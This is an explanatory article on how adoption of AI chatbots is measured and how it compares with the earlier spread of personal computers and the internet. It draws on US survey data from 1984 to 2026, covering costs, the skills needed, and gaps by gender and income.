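# Why AI chatbots spread to consumers faster than personal computers did, and who used them first

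## What counts as adopting a technology, and how is its spread measured?

A chatbot, or AI assistant, is a program that people type or speak to in ordinary language. It is a kind of generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. Well-known examples include ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Google's Gemini. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said at launch that the model could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes, and that it would be free to use during a "research preview".

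A personal computer is a machine small and cheap enough for one person or household to own. Companies began selling them to consumers in the 1970s, and they spread through homes and offices over the following decades. Economists compare them with AI chatbots because both are general-purpose tools that people use at work and at home, and because chatbots appear to have spread much faster. Testing that claim, and asking who adopted each technology first and why, requires a clear definition of adoption, since the word can describe both a household buying a computer in 1985 and a person sending ChatGPT a single question, which are very different levels of commitment.

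### The adoption curve

An adoption rate is the share of a stated population that uses a technology, under a stated definition of use. An adoption curve plots this rate against time since launch. The curve is usually S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Geroski, in *Models of Technology Diffusion*, treats this shape as the main pattern that theories of diffusion have to explain. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, illustrates it with electric motors in American factories. Their share of manufacturing horsepower was about 4 percent in 1898, grew steadily until about 1940, and levelled off near 90 percent, presumably because other motors suited some specialised jobs better.

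Economists have two main explanations for the S-shaped curve of adoption. In the first, people differ in how much they stand to gain from a technology, and most are somewhere in the middle. As the cost falls, a few enthusiasts buy first, followed by the large middle group and then the stragglers. In the second, often called the epidemic model, people learn about a technology from those who already have it. Adoption is slow at first because there are few people to learn from, and slows again towards the end because few are left to teach. Hall points out that combining the two explanations reinforces the S, so the general shape is weak evidence about the cause. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* says that the finer pattern of acceleration may be more informative, and cautions that the S appears "frequently, though not invariably".

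The epidemic account leads to a simple formula. Suppose that the number of new adopters in each period depends on how many people already use the technology multiplied by how many do not yet. *Heterogenity and the S-Shaped Diffusion Curve* shows that this assumption yields the logistic equation. With a ceiling added, its solution is

p(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the adoption rate at time t, in years since launch, and K is the ceiling, the adoption rate at which the curve levels off. The growth rate r sets how steep the curve is, and the midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling. The constant e is about 2.718.

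An invented product might have a ceiling of 80 percent, a growth rate of 1 and a midpoint four years after launch. At launch the formula gives 80 / (1 + e^4), or about 1.4 percent. Adoption is 9.5 percent after two years, 40 percent after four, 70.5 percent after six and 78.6 percent after eight. Halving the growth rate to 0.5 would double the time adoption takes to rise from a tenth of the ceiling to nine tenths, from 4.4 years to 8.8.

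The formula describes a finished curve much better than it predicts an unfinished one. A second product with the same growth rate, but a ceiling of only 40 percent and a midpoint in year 3.3, would stand at 8.6 percent after two years. The first product would be at 9.5 percent, and an ordinary survey could miss the difference. By year four, the second would be at 27 percent and the first at 40. It is therefore hard to estimate the ceiling from early data. The launch date matters too, because two technologies can climb equally steeply and still reach a majority many years apart if one spent longer on the flat part at the start.

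The S-curve also assumes that people who adopt a technology keep using it. Hall explains that buyers cannot recover the money and learning time they have already spent, so they lose by giving the technology up. She adds that people reverse the decision more easily when they have spent little money or time on it. This seems to apply to a free chatbot. Someone can try it for five minutes and never return, so it is important to know whether a statistic counts people who once tried the product or people who still use it.

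### One population, several adoption rates

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 40 have never used a chatbot, 25 have tried one but did not use it in the past week, 20 used one on some days of that week, and 15 used one every day. A journalist could truthfully report adoption as 60 percent (people who have ever used a chatbot), 35 percent (people who used one in the past week) or 15 percent (people who used one every day that week).

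Suppose also that 6 of the 35 weekly users have a second account, and that the 60 people who have ever used a chatbot live in 32 of the 40 households. Suppose too that 60 of the 100 people have jobs, with 40 of these workers at one large firm that uses AI and the other 20 at ten two-person firms that do not.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| People who have ever used a chatbot | 60 of 100 | 60% |
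| People who used one in the past week | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| People who used one every day that week | 15 of 100 | 15% |
| Accounts active in the past week, per 100 people | 41 | 41% |
| Households where someone has ever used one | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Firms that use AI | 1 of 11 | 9% |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 40 of 60 | 67% |

The last two rows describe the same eleven firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, explains why such figures differ in real data. About 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, while the 0.9 percent with 250 or more provide over half of all jobs, and large firms are the most likely to use AI. An adoption rate that counts every firm equally therefore mostly reflects small businesses, and weighting each firm by its number of employees makes the rate mostly reflect large ones. The weighted figure includes everyone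 whose employer uses AI, even those who don't use it themselves, so Allen treats it as an upper bound on access to the tools at work.

A percentage also depends on the group used as its base. The 15 daily users are 15 percent of the population, 25 percent of those who have ever used a chatbot and 43 percent of weekly users. The headline "43 percent use it daily" could be correct for weekly users but would greatly overstate daily use among the public.

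None of these rates measures intensity of use, which is how often, how long and for how many tasks people use a technology. If each daily user in the example spends three hours a week with a chatbot and each of the other 20 weekly users spends half an hour, the 15 daily users account for 45 of the 55 total hours. Economists call the number of users the extensive margin and the amount of use per user the intensive margin. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* observes that the two can move separately. A product can gain users for years while each person spends little time on it.

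### Surveys

Of the usual sources, only representative surveys set out to cover the whole population, including non-users, by questioning a sample chosen or weighted to resemble it. The US government's monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey (CPS), included questions on computer use from 1984. The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64, has tracked generative AI use since 2024. It is modelled on the CPS, so the two are well suited to comparison.

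Survey estimates of adoption can change sharply with the wording of the question. Until October 2025, the US Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and measured adoption rose from about 10 percent to 17 percent almost at once. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the new question, which picked up marketing, administration and other uses the old one missed. The bank's economists suspect that even the new version misses some uses, because the Census Bureau gives a few examples of AI, while the main European survey lists eight specific technologies.

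A survey question can also be worded too broadly. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses a European survey of workers that asks about any AI tool that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", which fits some older software as well as chatbots. Respondents who do not recognise the AI built into a spelling checker or a search page may instead under-report their use. These problems probably help explain why the 16 surveys of AI at work reviewed in *Measuring AI Uptake in the Workplace* (Crane, Green and Soto, 2025) produced estimates for mid-2024 ranging from about 5 to 40 percent. Surveys also disagree for reasons other than wording. Allen compared three from late 2025 and judged that their results differed mainly because they sampled different groups and because some counted firms and others people.

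Surveys of use also depend on people answering accurately. In an experiment at Middlebury College in Vermont, researchers gave some students a ChatGPT account for a study task and asked them about a week later what they had done with it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that permission to use AI raised use by 66 percentage points according to the account records and by 61 points according to the students. The students were much less accurate about particular tasks. The records showed that 29 percent of those allowed to use AI had used it to draft text, but only 17 percent said they had. Some may have forgotten, and some may have been reluctant to admit it.

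Reluctance to admit AI use seems to lower self-reported figures, at least on campuses. *Underreporting of AI use*, by Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas, reports a survey of 338 university students about their own AI use and that of their peers. According to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*, about 60 percent said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. In a follow-up survey, students attributed the gap largely to shame and worry about seeming incompetent. Some of the gap may also come from students overestimating their peers' use. In offices where managers push AI, employees could well overreport how much they use it.

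Some respondents to online surveys let a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 38.8 percent of participants recruited through the paid-task website MTurk said they had used AI to complete the survey, compared with none of those recruited through a competitor, Prolific. Some of the MTurk participants may have clicked that answer at random. Either way, a survey of AI use that recruits from such a pool has a distorted sample.

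### Company records

A company's own logs cover enormous numbers of people and don't depend on users remembering or admitting what they did. The typical mistake is to treat each account as a separate person. OpenAI usually measures weekly active users, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) defines an active user as one who sent at least one message in the seven days before the start of the month.

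User counts can be too high. According to Ars Technica's report *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, OpenAI admits that it may count someone twice if they have two accounts or use ChatGPT on two devices without logging in. Counts can also be too low, because several people may share an account or phone. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, 40 percent of respondents said they had lent their phones to other teachers so those teachers could use a chatbot.

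Logs also leave people out. OpenAI's 2026 figures cover individual plans and exclude users under 18, and its *How India uses ChatGPT* notes that with only consumer data "business use is likely understated". *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) also uses OpenAI's consumer records. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* lists logged-out users among the study's omissions and notes that the study inferred gender from first names. A firm's logs also omit people who use only a rival's product or no chatbot.

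Software can now start requests by itself, so activity can rise without any new users. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes ways for organisations to measure AI use from their own systems, assumes that a human begins each interaction but acknowledges that this is no longer true of every system.

### Estimates from web traffic and devices

Researchers without access to a company's logs can estimate use from visits to chatbot websites, as the World Bank has done with data from Semrush, a web-traffic firm. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, object that this method covers only internet users, leaving out roughly a third of the world's population. In their alternative, built at Microsoft, they use data from Windows computers to calculate the share of users who visit AI sites, then scale it up to the working-age population.

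The scaling introduces errors. Suppose 40 percent of a country's Windows users visit AI sites and the adjustment for people without a computer is 0.5. That gives 20 percent of the population using AI on a computer. If phones carry 0.6 times as much web traffic as computers, Misra and colleagues assume that 12 percent use AI on a phone. Adding the two would count some people twice, so they subtract the overlap expected if computer use and phone use were unrelated, which is 20 percent of 12 percent, or 2.4 points. This leaves an estimate of 29.6 percent. But people who use AI on one device are probably more likely to use it on the other, and if everyone in the example who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the correct figure would be 20 percent. Misra and colleagues accept that their assumption inflates the total, though they expect the effect to be slight.

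The method also drops anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, which raises the measured share. Many people, especially in parts of Europe, refuse to send Microsoft their data. If a country's consent rate is half the world average, the formula gives equal weight to the country's own figure and the global one. This pulls estimates for countries with poor data towards the world average, regardless of actual use there.

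### Percentage points and relative change

If adoption rises from 20 to 30 percent, it has risen by 10 percentage points, or by 50 percent relative to where it began. These two measures can rank the same cases in opposite orders. When the Census Bureau broadened its question to firms, measured adoption rose by 159 percent in manufacturing and 47 percent in professional services, according to Allen's figures. In percentage points, the increase was smaller in manufacturing (7.5) than in professional services (10.6). Manufacturing had the larger relative increase because it started from about 5 percent, while professional services started from about 23 percent.

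The same thing happens along a single S-curve. In the invented example with the 80 percent ceiling, adoption grows by more than 160 percent in the first year, a gain of only 2.4 percentage points, and by 86 percent in the fourth year, a gain of 18.5 points. A writer using growth rates could describe a slowdown, while one using percentage points could describe an acceleration. OpenAI's charts of regional growth compare each region's users with its own total in July 2023. They show only relative change, so a region can rank first in them while having the fewest users per head.

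The gap in use between two groups can grow in percentage points while shrinking as a ratio. If use rises from 20 to 40 percent in one group and from 10 to 25 percent in another, the gap widens from 10 points to 15, but the first group goes from being twice as likely as the second to use the technology to 1.6 times as likely.

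## What did people need in order to adopt a personal computer or the early internet?

Adopting a technology takes money, time to learn it, and effort to get access. Around 1980, a home computer was expensive and took weeks of practice to learn. The internet later added to what people had to buy and set up.

### The price of the machine

Three ready-built computers reached American consumers in 1977: the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, which the electronics chain Radio Shack sold. IBM, the dominant maker of large office computers, followed with the IBM PC in August 1981. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) treat the IBM PC as the first mass-market computer, and acknowledge that counting from 1977 would make the spread of computers look slower.

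Engadget's *The IBM PC turns 30* (2011) reprinted IBM's launch announcement, which listed three prices. The cheapest system used the family's television as a screen and an audio cassette player for storage. A "more typical" home system had its own display, one diskette drive and 64,000 bytes of memory, enough for roughly thirty pages of plain text. The table compares these prices with approximate list prices for other machines and with median US household income before tax in the same year.

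| Machine | Price | In 2025 dollars | Weeks of median household income |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRS-80 with screen, 1977 | $600 | $3,200 | 2.3 |
| Commodore PET, 1977 | $795 | $4,200 | 3.0 |
| Apple II without screen, 1977 | $1,298 | $6,900 | 5.0 |
| IBM PC, basic, 1981 | $1,565 | $5,500 | 4.3 |
| IBM PC, typical home system, 1981 | $3,005 | $10,600 | 8.2 |
| IBM PC, business system with printer, 1981 | $4,500 | $15,900 | 12.3 |
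| Typical home PC, mid-1990s | about $2,000 | $4,200 | 3.1 |

Some home computers were much cheaper than IBM's. Commodore launched the Commodore 64 at $595 in 1982, and a price war brought it down to about $200 the next year, or roughly half a week of the median household's income. *Computer Use in the United States* (Kominski, 1988) reported the first results of the Current Population Survey's questions on computers, which the Census Bureau asked in October 1984. About 70 percent of the households that owned a computer had bought it in 1983 or 1984, so the price war probably helped. Yet only 8.2 percent of households had one. A disk drive, a printer and most software cost extra, but price can't have been the only obstacle.

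### Learning to use it

A computer of 1977 did almost nothing when switched on except show a prompt where its owner could type instructions in BASIC, a simple programming language. To play a game on a TRS-80, the owner connected a cassette recorder, typed CLOAD, pressed play and waited while the machine read the program from tape, which could take minutes. If the recorder's volume was wrong, the load failed and the owner had to start again.

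The IBM PC usually ran DOS, an operating system that people controlled by typing commands. They had to remember commands such as DIR, which listed the files on a disk, and COPY, which copied them. Mistyping a command brought up the message "Bad command or file name", which didn't suggest the right command. File names were limited to eight characters plus a three-character ending. People had to format a new diskette before they could store anything on it, and formatting the wrong diskette erased its files. To install a program on a hard disk, they typically created a directory, copied the contents of several diskettes into it and set the program up for their printer.

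Buyers also had to learn which software would run on their machine, because a program written for one make usually failed on another. IBM tried to reduce this problem by promising, in its announcement, versions of two further operating systems, so that owners could move hundreds of existing applications to the new computer "with minimal modifications". Buyers presumably had to know what an operating system was to understand this promise.

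Graphical interfaces left people with much less to memorise, because they could recognise a command on the screen instead of recalling it. Apple's Macintosh, which went on sale in 1984 for $2,495, showed files as small pictures and commands in menus, and users selected them with a mouse. Microsoft's Windows brought the same approach to IBM-compatible machines and became common in the 1990s. Users still had to understand files and folders, save their work and install their own software.

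In the 1984 survey, the most common purpose named by adults who used a home computer was "learning to use" it, at 59 percent. Respondents could name several purposes, and about 45 percent named video games, 40 percent household records, and 33 percent word processing. Only 53 percent of adults who had a computer at home used it.

In Kominski's tables, income made almost no difference to whether adults with a computer at home used it. In the poorest households 54 percent did, compared with 56 percent in the richest. Education made a large difference. Among these adults, 64 percent of those with four or more years of college used the computer, compared with 44 percent of those who had stopped at the end of high school and 16 percent of those with eight years of schooling or less. Once a household had a computer, whether a person used it seems to have depended on being able to operate it and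 having something to do with it.

Experience with computers at work probably helped. Among adults with a computer at home, about 74 percent of those who used one at work also used the one at home, compared with about 44 percent of the rest (calculated from the same tables). Some of that difference must reflect the kinds of jobs people held, since an accountant has more use for a spreadsheet at home than a bricklayer does. But people who used computers at work had also learned on their employer's machines, during paid hours.

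Kominski and Newburger (1999) report in *Access Denied* that, among adults with a computer at home, the share who used it rose to 58 percent in 1989, 66 percent in 1993 and 71 percent in 1997. Computers may have become easier to use, or there may have been more to do with them, since by 1997 about a third of adults with a home computer were using the internet on it. The surveys can't separate these two explanations.

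### Who had a computer at home

Computer ownership was closely tied to income and education. In 1984, 22.9 percent of households with incomes of $50,000 or more had a computer, compared with 1.7 percent of those below $10,000. Sixteen percent of families with school-age children had one, compared with 5 percent of households without. Kominski and Newburger tracked the same groups through four rounds of the survey, and the table shows the percentage of households with a computer in some of those groups.

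| Households | 1984 | 1989 | 1993 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.9 | 14.4 | 22.8 | 36.6 |
| Income $10,000–14,999 | 3.3 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 12.9 |
| Income $25,000–34,999 | 11.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 31.7 |
| Income $75,000 or more | 22.1 | 43.8 | 60.2 | 75.9 |
| Householder with high school diploma only | 5.9 | 9.1 | 13.5 | 25.7 |
| Householder with bachelor's degree or more | 16.4 | 30.6 | 46.9 | 63.2 |

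Whether the gaps grew depends on the measure. College graduates led people with only a high school diploma by 10.5 percentage points in 1984 and 37.5 points in 1997, but the ratio between the two groups' rates fell from 2.8 to 2.5. The income rows are harder to compare across years because the brackets are not adjusted for inflation. The top bracket included about 2 percent of the households that reported an income in 1984 and 13 percent in 1997, so it covered a much less exclusive group by then.

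Kominski concluded that cost was a key factor limiting access, and Kominski and Newburger call affordability "a serious hurdle". Many families surely could not spare the money, but the tables don't prove that price explains the whole difference in access between income groups. Richer people also had more education and were more likely to hold managerial and professional jobs, in which computers were already common. Kominski and Newburger say that clarifying such differences would take a multivariate analysis, which examines several characteristics at once.

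### Women at the office, men and boys at home

Early home computer users were mostly men and teenage boys, but at work women were more likely than men to use a computer. In October 1984, 29.0 percent of employed women used one in their job, compared with 21.2 percent of employed men. Bick and colleagues restrict the same survey to ages 18 to 64 and chart almost identical figures of 29.6 and 21.6 percent. They describe the gap as 6 percentage points in their text, but it is about 8 in both their chart and the Census tables.

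Bick and colleagues attribute the women's lead to secretaries and other administrative workers, most of whom were women and whose employers computerised early. Kominski's figures on occupations allow a check. Technical, sales and administrative support jobs employed 45 percent of working women and 19 percent of working men, and more than a third of the people in those jobs used a computer. If men had held the same mix of jobs as women, and men within each broad occupation had still used computers at their actual rate, about 26 percent of men would have used a computer at work, instead of 20 percent. The women's figure was 27.4 percent, so the mix of jobs accounts for about four-fifths of the gap. These rates are slightly below the headline ones because they count people who did not answer as non-users.

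Women's lead at work grew to more than 12 percentage points by 1997, when 56.5 percent of employed women and 44.1 percent of employed men used a computer in their jobs.

Employed women used computers at work at a higher rate than employed men in 1984, but this doesn't show that women chose computers sooner, because employers bought the machines, picked the software and paid for the training. Some of these workers may never have used a personal computer, since the survey asked only whether they directly used "a computer", which could include a bank teller's terminal connected to a mainframe. Kominski also warns that high rates of computer use in an occupation did not imply more skill, pay or prestige. Because far fewer women than men were employed, the share of all adults who used a computer at work was slightly lower for women (13.9 percent) than for men (14.6 percent).

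At home, men used computers more than women did. They were only a little more likely to live with a computer (9.9 percent against 8.3), but 63 percent of the men who did so used it, compared with 43 percent of the women. Among these home users, 43 percent of men and 28 percent of women did job-related work on the computer. The contrast with the office figures makes sense given which jobs people took home, since a manager might finish a report there but a data-entry clerk's work stayed in the office.

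The gender gap in computer use began in childhood. When there was a computer at home, 80 percent of boys and 66 percent of girls used it, and boys used it on more days of the week. At school the difference was much smaller, 29 percent to 27. Advertisers in the early 1980s often pitched home computers at boys and their fathers. A household survey cannot measure the effect of that advertising, but Kominski's figures suggest it may have had one, because boys were more likely than girls to have a computer at home, by 16.8 percent to 13.6. Parents don't choose the sex of their children, so some families had probably bought a computer because they had a son.

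Across home, work and school combined, the two patterns nearly cancelled out. In 1984, 19.4 percent of men and 17.3 percent of women used a computer in at least one of these places. By 1989 the difference was half a percentage point, and in 1997 women were slightly ahead, at 47.3 percent to men's 47.0 percent.

### What the internet added

To go online in the mid-1990s, a household needed a computer, a modem and a contract with an internet service provider. The modem, which turned the computer's data into sounds that a telephone line could carry, typically cost between $100 and $200 if bought separately. Someone had to plug it into the phone socket, install the provider's software and enter a dial-in number, a user name and a password. Nobody could make a call on that line while the computer was connected. At 28,800 bits per second, a common speed at the time, a one-megabyte file took nearly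 five minutes to arrive.

Many providers charged by the hour. For much of the mid-1990s, America Online, the largest, charged $9.95 a month for five hours and $2.95 for each additional hour, so a person who spent an hour a day online would have paid about $84 a month. In December 1996 it switched to a flat fee of $19.95 a month, roughly $41 in 2025 dollars.

In August 2000, 89 percent of online households still used dial-up over an ordinary phone line, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Falling Through the Net* (2000). By then, 41.5 percent of all households had internet access and 51 percent had a computer. About 8.7 million households owned a computer but had never gone online.

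Among American households that had a computer but no internet access in 2000, the most common reason for not having it, at 31 percent, was that they did not want it. Cost came second at 17 percent, followed by being able to use the internet elsewhere (10 percent), lack of time (9 percent), and having a computer that was not capable of it (7 percent). Among those with incomes under $15,000, cost came first, at 33 percent. Only about 2 percent of all these households cited a lack of computer knowledge, but they already owned a computer and had therefore cleared the biggest hurdles in both money and learning. Nearly half of American households had no computer and were not asked, so the 2 percent figure does not show how much skill still mattered overall.

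About 4 million households had also given up their internet connection, most often because they no longer owned a computer. A household that has already paid for its computer still has to pay the internet provider every month, so it has to keep deciding that the connection is worth the money.

### How the internet's gaps changed

Although women led in office computing, men were more likely to use the early internet. In 1997, the first year the Census Bureau asked directly about internet use, 24.8 percent of men and 19.6 percent of women were online, whether at work or elsewhere. Men also led among people who used computers at work. Kominski and Newburger's tables imply that about 40 percent of the men in this group used the internet at work, compared with 27 percent of the women. Secretaries could use word processors without a connection, and employers may have been slow to pay for one.

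The gap between men and women then closed quickly. The Department of Commerce found that 34.2 percent of males and 31.4 percent of females aged three and over were online in December 1998. Twenty months later the figures were 44.6 and 44.2 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Women of prime working age had overtaken men, but older men were still ahead of older women.

Ono and Zavodny (2003), in *Gender and the Internet*, reached a similar conclusion from several surveys covering 1997 to 2001, using regressions that controlled for socioeconomic differences. Women were significantly less likely than men to be online in the mid-1990s, but this gap had disappeared by 2000. They also found that women who were online still used the internet less often and less intensely than men.

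Later polling broadly agrees, though it suggests that the gap between men and women had closed less completely. Pew found 61 percent of men and 57 percent of women online in 2002, and 68 and 66 percent in 2005, according to ClickZ's *The Online Battle of the Sexes*. Pew surveyed only adults, so older men's remaining lead would have affected its results more than the government's. Pew Research Center (2005) found that, among internet users, 44 percent of men and 39 percent of women went online several times a day. Men were also slightly more likely to have a high-speed connection at home, at 52 percent compared with 48 percent of women.

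Between December 1998 and August 2000, while the gender gap was vanishing, the income gap in household internet access grew from 53 percentage points to 65. The share of households with access rose from 7.1 to 12.7 percent among those with incomes under $15,000, and from 60.3 to 77.7 percent among those with $75,000 or more. In relative terms the poorer households were catching up, since the richer ones were 8.5 times as likely to have access in 1998 and 6.1 times as likely in 2000. The gap in individual use, which includes people who went online at work, at school or in a library, was smaller but also widened, from 45 points to 51.

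If two groups follow the same S-shaped curve a few years apart, the gap between them grows until the leading group starts to level off, then shrinks, so a widening gap like this one does not show that poorer households would never catch up. Home computers had been on sale for about two decades longer than internet access, and their income gap had almost stopped growing, going from 65 points to 67 over the same twenty months. Still, a family that bought its first computer in 2000 had spent many years without one.

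The gender gap was easier to close than the income gap because most men and women live together. Once a couple had paid for a computer, a modem and a provider, the second person could use them without paying more. A poor household couldn't share this way because the equipment was in somebody else's home. Women raising children without a partner gained less from sharing, and in August 2000 only 30 percent of their households had internet access, compared with 61 percent of married couples with children.

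## Have chatbots spread faster than computers and the internet did?

Bick and colleagues conclude that generative AI has spread faster than both the personal computer and the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. Most claims that chatbots spread faster than earlier technologies go back to their study, published in *Management Science* in 2026. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming began asking Americans about generative AI in June 2024, using the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which Bick and Blandin had run since 2020. Their questions were worded nearly the same as those the Census Bureau had asked about computers forty years earlier in the Current Population Survey (CPS). Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that they "recreated all of the question wording and the structure" of the CPS.

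### The survey

The respondents come from a panel of about 15 million Americans run by Qualtrics, a commercial survey company. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI in the Labor Market*, report that a valid response costs $5.50, of which the participant receives $1.65 to $2.75. The panel is not a random sample of the country, so Qualtrics targets invitations to match the population by gender, age, race, education, marital status, number of children, income and region. Just over 5,000 people answered in August 2024 and a similar number in November. Qualtrics drops anyone who rushes through or won't promise to answer thoughtfully, then filters out roughly another tenth of the responses as suspicious.

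Bick and colleagues next weight the answers. People aged 18 to 24 made up 11.7 percent of their 2024 respondents but 15.0 percent of the matching CPS sample, so on age alone each of them has to count as about 1.3 people. People with household incomes up to $50,000 made up 31.4 percent of respondents but only 26.1 percent of the CPS sample, so they count for less. A procedure called raking adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time, cycling through the characteristics until the sample matches the CPS on all of them. Bick and colleagues matched 48 characteristics and combinations of characteristics, including occupation and employment status, according to their appendix.

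Weighting can correct only for traits that the researchers observe. People who take online surveys for money may be more at ease with technology than others of the same age, income and education. If so, the sample contains too many AI users even after weighting. Bick and colleagues name this as their main worry. Traits they did not use in choosing the sample offer a partial check. Before weighting, the mix of occupations and industries was close to that in government data, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.89, but unemployed people made up 8.0 percent of respondents and 3.2 percent of the CPS sample. Among graduates, the most over-represented degree subject was computing, mathematics and statistics, as one would expect if the panel leaned towards technically minded people.

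Other surveys give similar results. In December 2024 the three economists added their questions to the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which uses a different online panel. It found that 40.7 percent of respondents used generative AI, compared with 39.6 percent in the RPS before a later revision. A quirk of the Qualtrics panel is therefore unlikely to explain the RPS result, though both surveys could share a bias common to paid online panels. A Pew survey is a better test because it drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, 27 percent of Pew's respondents aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues compare this with their own figure of 29 percent for August and November. The agreement is weaker than those two figures suggest, because Pew asked at least six months earlier and about any use ever, and the revision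 later raised the RPS figure for ChatGPT to 32 percent. The online panel may well overstate adoption by a few points.

The questions closely follow those in the CPS. "Do you use a computer for your job?" became "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The second CPS question was about using a computer "at home". Bick and colleagues changed this to using generative AI outside the job, because people use chatbots on their phones wherever they are. Anyone who answers yes to either question counts as a user. The remaining difference is that one adult usually answers the CPS for the whole household and may not know what everyone else does, whereas RPS respondents answer only for themselves.

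### Why 40 percent became 45

Bick and colleagues reported in a February 2025 working paper that 39.6 percent of working-age adults used generative AI in late 2024. The published version gives 45 percent for the same surveys because the researchers had found a fault in the order of their questions.

Until August 2025, Bick and colleagues first asked people whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked only those who said yes about their use. In that month's survey, they randomly assigned respondents to the old order or a new one. The new order began with use, and people who said no could then give never having heard of generative AI as their reason. The share who had heard of it was 79.6 percent under the old order and 88.4 percent under the new one. Among those who had heard of it, about the same share used it in both groups. Bick and colleagues suspect that some people said they hadn't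 heard of it because they guessed this would spare them further questions.

The new order raised awareness from 79.6 to 88.4 percent, a factor of 1.11. Multiplying the old estimate of 39.6 percent by that factor gives 44.0 percent, which accounts for most of the correction to 45. The actual adjustment gave extra weight to users within groups defined by gender, age, education and employment, and it added 5 to 6 percentage points.

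Applying an experiment from August 2025 to surveys from 2024 assumes that the bias was as large a year earlier. The evidence for this is that awareness under the old question order barely moved, from 79.4 percent in August 2024 to 79.6 percent in August 2025. That stability is a little odd for a technology gaining millions of users, and it fits the suspicion that many people who said "no" were avoiding questions. The correction seems to be in the right direction, and the new order is also closer to the government's, since the CPS didn't begin by asking people whether they had heard of computers. But the size of the 2024 adjustment is an estimate. Older articles still give the lower numbers, and the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* now carries a note pointing readers to the revised ones.

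The revision also affected what the economists concluded about work. In the working paper, 26.5 percent of employed people used generative AI for their jobs about two years after ChatGPT's launch, and 25 percent had used a computer at work in 1984, three years after the IBM PC's. They called the two technologies equally fast. The correction raised the AI figure to about 32 percent. When Bick and colleagues revised the paper in October 2025, they gave the new overall estimate of 45 percent but still described adoption at work as "as fast as" the PC's. They wrote "faster than" only in the published version. The stronger wording is reasonable on the corrected numbers, but the lead is about seven points, and most of it comes from the reweighting.

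### From 45 to 62 percent

Bick, Blandin and Deming now repeat the survey every quarter. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, they report these adoption rates for Americans aged 18 to 64.

| Quarter | Use generative AI | Years since ChatGPT's launch (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 1.7 |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 2.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 48.0% | 2.2 |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 2.5 |
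| Q3 2025 | 54.5% | 2.7 |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 3.0 |
| Q1 2026 | 57.9% | 3.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 3.5 |

The share of working-age adults who used chatbots passed half in the second quarter of 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT appeared. Use at work grew from 33.3 to 45.2 percent of employed adults, and use outside work grew from 36.0 to 54.8 percent of all working-age adults.

The apparent slowdown in late 2025 and the jump in spring 2026 may both be partly noise, since even a perfectly random sample of 5,000 people would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. Annual changes are much steadier than quarterly ones. In November 2025, *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that adoption had risen 10 points in twelve months, and it rose 9.9 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

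The personal computer spread far more slowly. About 20 percent of working-age adults used a computer in 1984, three years after the IBM PC came out, and 70 percent did in 2003, 22 years after. The 1984 figure probably overstates PC use, since the CPS question also counted terminals connected to an office mainframe.

Generative AI's lead over the internet is smaller. Bick and colleagues date the internet's mass-market launch to April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its network and commercial traffic took over. For the early years, they use estimates from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, which show that about 20 percent of Americans of all ages were online in year two and 60 percent in year seven. A straight line between those points gives about 32 percent at three and a half years. The Department of Commerce's survey for December 1998,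 three years and eight months after the launch date, supports this estimate, with roughly a third of Americans aged three and over online. Generative AI had reached almost twice that share at a similar time after its launch.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to the whole comparison in 2024. He pointed out that the 40 percent would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for a single limerick in the past month, while people who spent thousands of dollars on an early PC used it much more than that (Goldman, 2024, *Researchers disagree about the speed of gen AI adoption*). He is right that the survey's yes-or-no question treats these people alike, so the comparison shows how many people adopted each technology, not how much they used it.

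### Moving the start dates

All of these comparisons depend on the start date chosen for each technology. Bick and colleagues chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the first mass-market product of each kind, and printed its answers in an appendix. Other dates might change the result.

The obvious alternative starting year for the PC is 1977, when the Apple II came out. That start puts the 20 percent figure for 1984 in year seven and the 70 percent figure for 2003 in year 26, so counting from 1981 makes the PC's spread look faster.

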